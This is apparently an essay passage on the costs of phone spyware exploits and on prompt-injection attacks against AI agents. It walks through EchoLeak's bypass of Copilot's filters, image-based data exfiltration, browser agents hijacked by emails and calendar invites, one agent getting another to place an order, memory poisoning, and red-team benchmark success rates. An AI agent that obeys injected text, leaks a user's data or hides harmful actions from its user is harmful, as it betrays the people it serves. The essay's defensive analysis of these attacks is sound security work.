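Many governments pay a company such as NSO for a working spyware system instead of buying exploits directly, and the company has to find new exploits when the old ones stop working. NSO's 2016 prices, which the press reported that year, are the best guide to the cost per person targeted.

NSO charged $500,000 to install the system and $650,000 to attack ten iPhone or Android users. A customer with ten targets therefore paid $1.15 million, or $115,000 for each. After that, the customer could add one of several packages:

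| Package added to the first ten targets | Price of package | Price per added target | Average over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $115,000 |
| 10 more | $150,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 |
| 20 more | $250,000 | $12,500 | about $46,700 |
| 50 more | $500,000 | $10,000 | $27,500 |
| 100 more | $800,000 | $8,000 | about $17,700 |

The eleventh target was far cheaper than the tenth because the customer had already paid for the system. Leaked Intellexa documents give a similar figure, about €9,000 per successful infection. The two companies' prices come from different documents and may not cover the same services, but both suggest that infecting one more phone costs thousands of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands.

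The initial cost kept out almost everyone except governments, and contracts were often much larger than the listed minimum. Mexico's attorney general's office signed one for $32 million in 2014, and the Mexican government has disclosed 31 contracts from 2011 to 2018, worth $61 million in total. Ghana's telecommunications regulator agreed to pay a reseller $8 million for a system the reseller was buying from NSO for $5.5 million.

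Buying exploits directly is beyond most budgets too. In 2013, the US National Security Agency had $25.1 million for secret purchases of software flaws. At Crowdfense's highest 2024 offer, that budget would pay for three iPhone exploit chains.

The risk of discovery, as well as price, helps explain why governments with spyware attack so few people. At $8,000 each, infecting ten thousand phones would cost $80 million, which a rich state could afford. But each infected phone is another chance for someone to discover the exploit, and discovery on one phone was enough to end FORCEDENTRY for all of NSO's customers. A customer that infects thousands of phones therefore risks losing access to the few targets that matter most to it.

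Someone like Ana was therefore fairly safe from this kind of attack. A dishonest supplier couldn't afford it, and a government that could afford it would have little reason to risk it on her.

### When expensive exploits become cheap

This protection depends on the owners of exploits keeping control of them, and in 2025 and 2026 several lost it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows one set of iPhone exploits through three owners in one year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. By the summer, suspected Russian spies were using the same code on selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals were using it on many fake Chinese financial websites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

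The set, which its developers called Coruna, contained 23 exploits forming five complete chains. Google doesn't know how it changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Apple had already fixed the flaws, so the criminals had little reason to worry about exposing the exploits and only needed enough people who hadn't updated their phones.

A newer chain, DarkSword, spread even further. It uses six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes attacks on people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine from November 2025 onwards. The attackers included a Turkish surveillance company's customers and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

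The group behind the Saudi attacks used a program that sometimes picked the wrong exploit for the version of iOS on the victim's phone. The program also didn't account for a version that had been out for two months. The people who wrote the exploits must have been very capable, but evidently a group could use them with less skill.

In March 2026, someone put a version of DarkSword on GitHub, where anyone could copy it. According to 9to5Mac, Matthias Frielingsdorf of the phone security company iVerify said the exploits would work straight away, with "no iOS expertise required". CyberScoop estimated that hundreds of millions of iPhones could be vulnerable. By July, at least seven unrelated operators were running DarkSword, according to Censys' *What Is DarkSword?*, and one of them had well over a hundred websites.

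The attacks continued into the autumn. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian government report on attackers who planted DarkSword on news and government websites. In November, *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (AppleInsider, 2026) covered a security report in which criminals accounted for most detections of advanced iPhone spyware.

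So $8,000 per target is no longer the minimum cost of an attack. Someone with a copy of DarkSword can attack each additional visitor to a website for almost nothing, so they don't need to choose victims carefully. Ana could be a victim if she opened a website that delivers the exploit on an old version of iOS.

But both sets of exploits work through web pages, so their users can't attack a chosen person with a message, as FORCEDENTRY's users could. They also fail on updated phones. Apple had fixed all six DarkSword flaws by iOS 26.3 and issued an emergency update on 11 March for devices that couldn't run recent versions. A zero-click chain that works on a fully updated phone still costs much more.

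### Will AI make exploits cheap?

AI models can now find flaws in well-tested software cheaply. Pesoli and colleagues examine a test in which Anthropic ran its Mythos Preview model a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

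These sums are tiny compared with the prices that brokers advertise, but they pay for findings that someone still has to check, since a finding may turn out to be a duplicate or harmless. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser for two weeks, the company submitted 112 reports, of which 22 described real vulnerabilities, or about five reports for each vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking would add $255 to $2,545 to the cost of each real vulnerability if an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour spent between half an hour and two hours on each report.

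Writing an exploit takes still more work. In the same project, several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. But they worked only in a test environment with some of Firefox's security features removed, and the browser's other defences would have stopped them. A buyer who pays millions expects a chain of exploits that gets through all of those defences, works reliably and stays hidden.

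Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect the market to split rather than collapse. They predict that unchecked reports will become cheap, that software makers will pay well for reports that include proof and a fix, and that working exploit chains will remain a separate, expensive product.

AI could even make such chains scarcer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for a single Firefox release. Some of those bugs may have been part of an exploit that a government or broker was keeping for later. A chain stops working when any bug it depends on is fixed, so fixing many bugs can disable more exploits than the developers know about.

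The counterargument is that attackers can use the same models. The $2,000 exploits came from a model released in early 2026, and models have improved so much since then that the experiment is a poor guide to what they can do now. Pesoli and colleagues themselves say that future systems may greatly speed up the later stages of exploit work. If exploit chains became plentiful, brokers would have no reason to keep offering millions for them, and a sustained fall in their offers would be one of the first public signs that this had happened.

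AI may help attackers most at the cheap end of the exploit market, where no broker is involved. Anyone who studies a fix can see where the flaw was, and attackers are already quick. The security company VulnCheck identified 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and about 29 percent of them were exploited on or before the day they were published. A model that turns a new fix into an exploit within hours would help criminals attack everyone who hasn't updated. Finding more flaws wouldn't help defenders much with this problem unless they could also deliver fixes faster. That may be difficult for volunteers who maintain free software, because they have to review the extra reports in their spare time.

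Attackers also don't need an exploit when something cheaper will work. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20 percent of breaches, stolen or misused login details in 22 percent and phishing in 16 percent. The high price of a phone exploit protects someone's email only if the phone is the easiest way to reach it, and an AI assistant with access to the same mailbox may be an easier route.

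## What can reach an agent that could not reach a phone's message parser?

FORCEDENTRY got into iPhones because an incoming message could reach more than 20 image decoders, and Apple responded partly by reducing that number. Nobody could make a similar list for Ana's assistant, because it reads ordinary language. A stranger can reach it through any text it reads, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a comment in a shared document.

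A decoder also has very little access, so after taking one over, NSO's developers still had to break out of a restricted process. Ana's assistant can already read her mailbox and send from it, so a stranger whose email gets the assistant to follow instructions doesn't need a second exploit to use that access.

### What an agent reads, sees and does

An agent's attack surface has three parts: what it reads, what private data it can see, and what it can do or send.

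Some of the things an agent reads don't look like messages. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits tested several web browsers with built-in agents and got its text to the agents through web pages, PDF files and an Instagram direct message. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, from Zenity, which sells security for agents, adds calendar invitations and false entries in the browser's history. An agent that consults the history takes those entries as a record of what its user has done.

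The private data an agent can reach can include most of what a person has at work. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, searches the user's mailbox, stored files and chats, and the company's internal sites. It is supposed to show employees only what they are allowed to open, but this rule doesn't stop an outsider whose text has influenced an employee's assistant, because the assistant is allowed to open whatever the employee can. A browser agent may have access to even more, since it can use every site where its owner is logged in, including the bank's.

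Opening a web page is an action, just as sending an email or sharing a folder is. To fetch a page or picture, a computer sends the address of that page or picture to the server that holds it, and the address can contain extra text. If that text is a password, whoever runs the server can read it in the server's records. An assistant that can only look things up can therefore still leak data. Trail of Bits counts every tool that can make a web request as a way for data to leave, and its researchers leaked data even through requests to well-known sites that the browser allowed.

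They also found a less obvious danger, which is that the agent can change something in the user's accounts. In one test, a web page got the agent to log the user in to the attacker's account. The agent didn't have to find or send any private data, because the user might then type it into the account, thinking the account was their own.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns users against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the content that make the agent collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

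This kind of theft works only if the agent has private data, reads content from strangers and can send data out. An agent that reads strangers' email but has no private data has nothing to steal. If it has private data but reads only what its owner wrote, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send data out, it may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the attacker receives nothing.

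A mailbox supplies two of the three by itself, because it contains private mail and mail from strangers. Ana's assistant also has the third, since it can send mail. Suppose she takes that permission away and lets it only write drafts. A month later she adds a connector, a link between the assistant and another service, so that it can check prices on suppliers' websites. The assistant now has all three again, because it can include text from her email in its requests for web pages, even though the connector itself has no access to her email and probably seems harmless.

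The number of possible routes also grows faster than the number of connectors. An assistant with two sources of untrusted content (email and calendar invitations), three stores of private data (email, calendar and files) and one exit for data has 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 combinations of source, store and exit. A web connector adds one source and one exit, which raises the total to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Not all of them would work in practice, but whoever is responsible for the assistant has to consider them all.

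Often nobody checks the combination of tools connected to an assistant, because the tools come from different companies. Each company can check its own tool, but only the user knows which others are connected. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of plugging tools into an assistant, because it encourages people to mix them.

Sometimes a single connector has all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public problem reports that anyone can write, open private projects, and propose code changes in a way that exposed private material to outsiders.

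The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that lacks one of its three parts can still do damage. Trail of Bits got agents to give users false information just by having the agents read a document. In the contest scenario with the contract deadline, the attacker hid an urgent email from its recipient, which didn't require sending any data out. An agent that can delete files or place orders can also cause harm without leaking data.

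Willison says that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three. The difficulty depends on the model and its protections, and some of the products he lists had several. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best-documented case.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. In January 2025 it reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal company data by sending an employee one email. The group called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The main accounts are *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written by one of the finders, and *EchoLeak*, a case study by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral of George Washington University.

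The email did nothing when it arrived. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot searched the mailbox and files for relevant material. If the search returned the attacker's email, Copilot added the email's text to the model's input alongside the company's internal documents.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead says the attack is triggered when Copilot scans email in the background. Ravia's account is more reliable here because it comes from the people who built the attack, and the case study agrees with it. Aim Labs made a long wait less likely by finding a way to get Copilot to retrieve the email for many different questions.

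Microsoft had put several protections between such an email and the company's data, and the attack got past four of them.

The first was a filter meant to block prompt injection before it reaches the model. It let the email through because the text looked like ordinary business correspondence. Ravia points out that such filters need many real examples to learn from, and that good collections are scarce.

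The second removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, because a link's address could contain company data. But links can be written in more than one way, and Microsoft's software missed some of them. At this point Aim Labs had a one-click attack, since the employee still had to follow the link.

Using a picture instead of a link made the click unnecessary, because a browser automatically loads the pictures in an answer. The request for a picture can contain data, just as a link can. Copilot's software also removed outside pictures, but this filter had the same gap.

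The last protection was a list of sites from which the browser could load pictures when displaying Copilot. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were. One of them, a Teams service, would fetch material from any outside address, so when the browser contacted it, the service passed the request on to the attacker. Aim Labs had first found another Microsoft service that did the same, but that one worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker.

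Data could leave through the program that displayed Copilot's answers. Copilot itself couldn't send email, so anyone checking its list of tools might have missed this route. The attack could also stop Copilot from naming the email as a source, which left the employee with little reason to suspect the email.

The attacker could get anything in the model's input for that conversation, including earlier messages and the documents Copilot had retrieved. That data could be very sensitive, but it's much less than Pegasus takes from a phone, where it stays installed and keeps collecting more.

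Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025, found more problems in May and had finished by the time Aim Labs published on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. According to the case study, Copilot now strips embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. Keeping those messages out is the more fundamental change, but it makes Copilot less useful to anyone who wants help with a customer's email.

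Microsoft says the attack affected no customers, and Aim Labs knows of none. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation, but CISA made it three days after the announcement, so it adds little. Microsoft's statement is better evidence because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, where the company can look for traces of an attack, although outsiders have little means of checking the statement.

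Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability in a major application. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post that takes its title from Ravia's, Willison (2025) replied that it extended an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are reasonable. In most earlier cases, according to Ravia, the user had pointed the chatbot at the malicious item or the attacker could steal only certain data. But Willison's list of products with such flaws begins with ChatGPT in April 2023, and their makers had usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave, as Microsoft mostly did with EchoLeak.

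### EchoLeak and FORCEDENTRY compared

Gruss described EchoLeak to Goldman as the equivalent of a zero-click attack on a phone.

| | FORCEDENTRY (2021) | EchoLeak (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An iMessage attachment | An email |
| What the target had to do | Nothing | Ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email |
| The flaw | An arithmetic mistake in an image decoder that strangers' files could reach | A model that followed an outsider's text, and gaps in the controls on its answers |
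| Skill needed | Very high: the developers built a simple computer out of drawing commands | High to find, with about three months of research, but low to reuse |
| What the attacker gained | Control of the phone and lasting surveillance | The data in one Copilot conversation |
| Known victims | Yes, including a Saudi activist | None |
| Who installed the fix | Each owner | Microsoft, on its own servers |
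| Does a patch close the class? | No, but safer code and sandboxes can close much of it | No: it closes particular ways out, and the model can still follow an outsider's text |

One row of the table favors the agent's defenders. Microsoft could protect every Copilot customer at once without asking them to do anything, whereas phone owners have to wait for a fix and then install it.

The comparison also works well for the second half of EchoLeak. The overlooked links and the permissive Teams service were ordinary software mistakes. Programmers can correct such mistakes and test the fix, as Apple's programmers did with the image decoder.

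An image format has a specification, so an engineer can say exactly what a phone's decoder should do with any file. Writing outside its own memory is never part of that, so a decoder that does so has a defect in its fixed code. An agent is meant to respond to text, and no specification says which requests it should follow. Suppose a supplier emails Ana's firm to ask for another copy of last month's order. Ana wants her agent to find the order and send it. If the same supplier asks what a competing supplier charges, she wants the agent to refuse. Both are requests from an outsider for a document in her files, so the agent has to judge from the context, and an attacker can write much of that context.

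In security engineering, a "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls a system built on a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking, but a language model can't do that check reliably. The NCSC therefore advises builders to plan for an attacker who can use the agent's tools directly, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

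Patches haven't eliminated this class of vulnerability on phones either. NSO exploited an image decoder again two years after FORCEDENTRY. But phone makers have general remedies, such as Apple's compiler check, that work even against undiscovered memory errors. Nobody has an equivalent that guarantees a language model will ignore the wrong instructions and still follow the right ones.

Trail of Bits prefers a comparison with the early web, which fits browser agents better. Web pages could once run code inside other sites or misuse a visitor's login there. Browser makers responded with the same-origin policy, which keeps a page from one site from accessing another site's data. A browser agent gets around this policy because it reads all the pages and can carry information between them. The comparison also gives more reason for hope, since web developers eventually got those problems largely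 under control.

### What researchers found in 2026

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a one-click attack in which the outsider's text arrived inside a link to microsoft.com, which email filters were unlikely to block. When an employee opened the link, Copilot treated the text as the employee's request and searched the mailbox, calendar and company files.

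Two older kinds of mistake then let the data out. Microsoft's software made Copilot's answers harmless only once they were complete, but the browser displayed them while Copilot was still writing, so a picture could load before that step. The list of permitted picture sites also included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which would fetch a picture from an outside address. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way. Microsoft had fixed that route, but a list of permitted sites is unsafe if an outsider can use any of them to pass data on. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has fixed it.

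In August, Varonis reported a similar one-click attack, RovoBlast, on the assistant of the software company Atlassian. The assistant had access to Atlassian's own products and, through connectors, to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack, so a link that manipulated the assistant could also expose data that a customer kept with three other companies.

#### Browsers

Zenity reported successful attacks on five browser agents, from Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome to summarise the inbox, and a malicious email got the extension to give the attacker access to the user's Gmail and whole Google Drive. Access to the mailbox also gave the attacker a way into other accounts, because many services send password resets by email. Zenity calls these attacks zero-click, but here the user had to ask for the summary, as with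 EchoLeak.

Another attack used two agents to get around a restriction on purchases. OpenAI had blocked its Atlas browser from completing purchases, but Atlas could still send messages to Rufus, the shopping assistant on Amazon's website. Zenity's researchers got Atlas to request an order from Rufus, and Rufus placed it. OpenAI's restriction didn't cover purchases that Atlas requested through another company's agent.

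After a malicious calendar invitation led Perplexity's browser to read private files on the user's computer, Perplexity blocked its agent from opening such files. Zenity got around the block twice. This is still the right kind of protection because it doesn't rely on the model, but it has to cover every route to the files.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported in August that the Claude and Atlas attacks remained unpatched, although Zenity had told both companies about them by January. OpenAI had acknowledged Zenity's report, and Anthropic had classified the one it received as "informative", a label companies generally use when they don't plan a specific fix. SecurityWeek explains that there is no easy patch for Atlas because the attack relies on the browser's intended function, which is to read pages and act on them across the user's accounts.

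Other software in the browser can also reach an agent. The Claude extension has nine built-in tasks, some of which read Gmail, Google Docs or the calendar, and it starts them when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension didn't check that the click came from a person, so a second extension could fake one. Manifold Security found the problem and published it in July. Anthropic had restricted outside programs to this fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw, but the faked clicks still worked eight versions later (The Hacker News, 2026).

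This attack is weaker than the others because the user must already have installed a malicious extension that can run on Claude's website and, in the default mode, must still approve the task. But if the user has switched to "Act without asking", the agent reads the data silently.

#### Memory

Radware (2026), another security company, announced in January that it had used a malicious email to plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, an attack it called ZombieAgent. ChatGPT then followed the instructions each time the person used it. *ZombieAgent* notes that memory is on by default and that ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Teams and GitHub.

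The theft happened on OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer would have found no trace of it in the records of its own computers and network. Radware sells security products and has an interest in pointing out what existing ones miss, but this gap follows from where ChatGPT runs. It is a drawback of running an agent on the vendor's servers, which also let Microsoft fix Copilot for everyone at once. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

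Fixing one product didn't solve the problem. In July, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported that a single email could plant a false memory in several personal agents, without the agent mentioning it, and change what the agent did in a later conversation. The memory could be a false fact that doesn't look like an instruction, such as a note in Ana's assistant that the paper supplier has changed its bank account.

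Zhang and colleagues explain why an owner might not notice. Some agents keep their memory in files on a server, and others in a database that isn't meant for people to read. An agent working in the background may contact its owner only under certain conditions, such as when an urgent email arrives. But background work and ordinary conversations use the same memory. A note the assistant saved while checking email at 3 a.m. on Sunday can affect its answer to Ana on Monday, when she is paying attention.

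On phones, this kind of persistence costs attackers extra, because a restart normally clears spyware. An agent's memory is meant to last, so an attacker who gets something into it doesn't have to find a way to survive a restart. Deleting the email afterwards doesn't delete the memory, and Ana would have to know the false note was there before she could remove it.

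## How often do such attacks succeed in controlled tests?

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both worked, but researchers publish the attacks that succeed and rarely list the ones that failed. Measuring how often attacks succeed requires counting every attempt. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

In one large public competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, depending on the model. In a smaller test with live accounts, it ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 percent. The tests counted different things, and Ana couldn't use either range to estimate how likely an attack on her own assistant is to succeed.

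### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them (3.2 percent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

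The agent used tools in 18 of the scenarios, for example to handle email or control home devices. It worked on software in 15 and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. The website hid the models' names so participants couldn't target a company they disliked or avoid a model with a strong reputation.

An attack normally had to meet two conditions, though nine scenarios checked only one of them. First, the agent had to take a particular harmful action, which a program checked. Second, the agent's final answer had to show no sign of the attack or the harmful action. A separate judge scored the answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each. The organisers added the second condition because users mostly see only the final answer.

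This lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the second condition in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives the 8.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 met the second condition in only 24 percent of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. For an assistant that works at three on a Sunday morning, the harmful-action rates may be the relevant ones, because even an honest summary reaches Ana after the damage.

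Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. (The other four belonged to a trial round.) Against Claude Opus 4.5 they succeeded in 13 scenarios, and about 12,000 attempts on that model produced no working attack in the other 24. The 0.5 percent success rate against Opus 4.5 is therefore an average over 13 scenarios where attacks occasionally worked and 24 where none did.

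More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on a hard science test, but 8.5 percent of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8 percent on Kimi. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance to attacks was weak and could have been due to chance. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist better. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

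#### Attacks that work on several models

The researchers also tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model in the competition. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack developed against a resistant model is therefore more useful to an attacker, who may not need to know which model the target uses.

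Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests a weakness that many models share, perhaps in how developers train them to follow instructions.

The 8,648 successful attacks represent far fewer different ideas, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted an attack with one word changed as new. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that in security testing generally, a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. Zorz also reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, so a longer list isn't necessarily more useful to a defender.

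#### What the design favours

Participants knew the conversation and the target action in advance, and they could also watch the agent respond, change their text and try again. A stranger writing to Ana would lack these advantages. Most of the models ran with "thinking" switched off, so they didn't work through the problem before acting. This may also have helped the attackers. The repeated attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35 percent of the time with thinking off and 30 percent with it on.

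On the other hand, each attack had only one turn, so a participant couldn't send a second message that built on the agent's reply, as a patient fraudster might.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That's reasonable with respect to what the attackers knew, but I would not read the rates as a limit on what a skilled attacker can do.

The averages include beginners' attempts and first drafts, and participants thought only about a quarter of their attempts were worth submitting for judging. An expert with a polished attack should succeed more often.

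### A test with live accounts

In the competition, the agents' tools were often simulations that sent no real messages. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) instead tested an agent with working accounts. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a rented server. They connected it to test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance.

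The researchers prepared 169 attacks with five goals, including sending out a summary of the inbox, weakening a security setting and transferring cryptocurrency. Email, files on the server and public web posts carried 50 attacks each, group chats carried 15 and shared code carried four. A language model judged the results. When an attack should have had a real effect, the researchers also checked for that effect, for example in the sent mail or the transaction records. An attack could count as successful even if the agent hid nothing.

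The researchers ran all the tests on five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In total, 18 attacks (10.7 percent) succeeded against the most resistant model and 50 (29.6 percent) against the least resistant.

Group-chat attacks had a large effect on these totals. Zhao and colleagues report that they were "uniformly successful" on all five models. If that means all 15 worked on every model, they made up 15 of the 18 successes on the most resistant one. Without them, the success rate would be 3 out of 154 (about 2 percent) for the most resistant model and 35 out of 154 (about 23 percent) for the least resistant. The relative gap between the two would be much wider than in the totals.

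In the group-chat attacks, an unverified member mentioned the agent and made a request. Zhao and colleagues note that the software around a model can label outside content as though it carried instructions, and they discuss group chats in particular. If the software presents a stranger's message as a request from someone entitled to make it, a more careful model may not help much. LivePI therefore measures a whole installation, including how OpenClaw handles its messages, whereas the competition mostly compared models.

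The result for shared code is much less certain. Many of those attacks succeeded, with serious consequences, but there were only four, so a single success or failure changes the success rate by 25 percentage points.

### What the developers report

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran before release. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, dated 1 September, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers should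 have somewhat more protection than the model alone provides.

Both statements compare Anthropic's models with its earlier ones, so they show the direction of change but not how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 had more useful detail. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model was working on code in a restricted setting. When it operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards reduced that 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have greatly overestimated how well the model resists attacks when it operates a graphical interface.

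Defenses have also gotten worse at least once. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic had reported this in the card, but Simula's researchers objected that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks, which come from the person giving the agent its instructions, and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. Direct attacks therefore succeeded 0.01 percent of the time and indirect attacks 2.87 percent, nearly 300 times as often. The figure for indirect attacks is the relevant one for Ana, since her supplier can't type into her assistant.

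*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's right, the attacks in other benchmarks failed partly because they were weak.

Dziemian and colleagues provide some evidence from outside Google that its models had already become more resistant to attack. When they repeated the competition's successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This gap slightly overstates the improvement, because participants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro.

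### Why the rates don't belong in one ranking

Claude Opus 4.5 alone has at least five different rates, so ranking it far above the LivePI models by its 0.5 percent rate would be misleading. The last two rates in the table below come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the rate measures for Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
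|---|---|
| Competition: harmful action taken and hidden, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition: harmful action taken, hidden or not | Roughly 2% |
| Repeat of attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |

The highest figure is 126 times the lowest for the same model, so a company could advertise the first row and a rival could quote the last, both truthfully.

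The success rate also depends on the owner's instructions to the agent. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read the logs of cloud software and repair faults. A log is a running record of what a program has done, and it can contain text from outside. Shah tried 32 attacks five times each on every model. When the agents were told to carry out repairs, the success rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. When one line in the instructions told the same models not to carry out any repairs, the success rate of the same attacks fell to zero for most models and to 30 percent for Llama.

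A fair comparison should change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026), based on a study of 14 models, takes this approach and uses adaptive attacks. If the task, the tools and the attacker's effort stay the same, for example, researchers can attribute a difference in success rates to the model. Otherwise, a lower rate in one test than in another may only mean that the attackers had a harder job.

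### Why fixed tests understate a persistent attacker

A fixed test uses the same prewritten attacks on every model. This makes it easy to repeat, and it works well for checking whether an update has broken something. But it doesn't account for an attacker's ability to change the attack after meeting a defence.

The problem gets worse as a test becomes well known, because developers can train their models on the published attacks or similar ones. The score then improves even if a new attack would work as well as before.

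Adaptive testing lets the attacker study the defence and revise the attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Those zeros may have been accurate for the attacks in the original tests, but they were a poor guide to how the defences would perform against attacks designed to beat them.

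The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments on hijacking agents. NIST, the center's parent agency, says evaluations need to be adaptive even when new systems can withstand known attacks. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition with new scenarios and current models for the same reason.

A drawback of adaptive tests is that the results depend on who attacks. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the competition, and a different group might have produced different rates. Still, a low success rate against strong, adaptive attackers is much better evidence of security than a zero success rate against an old list of attacks.

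### What a small rate means after many attempts

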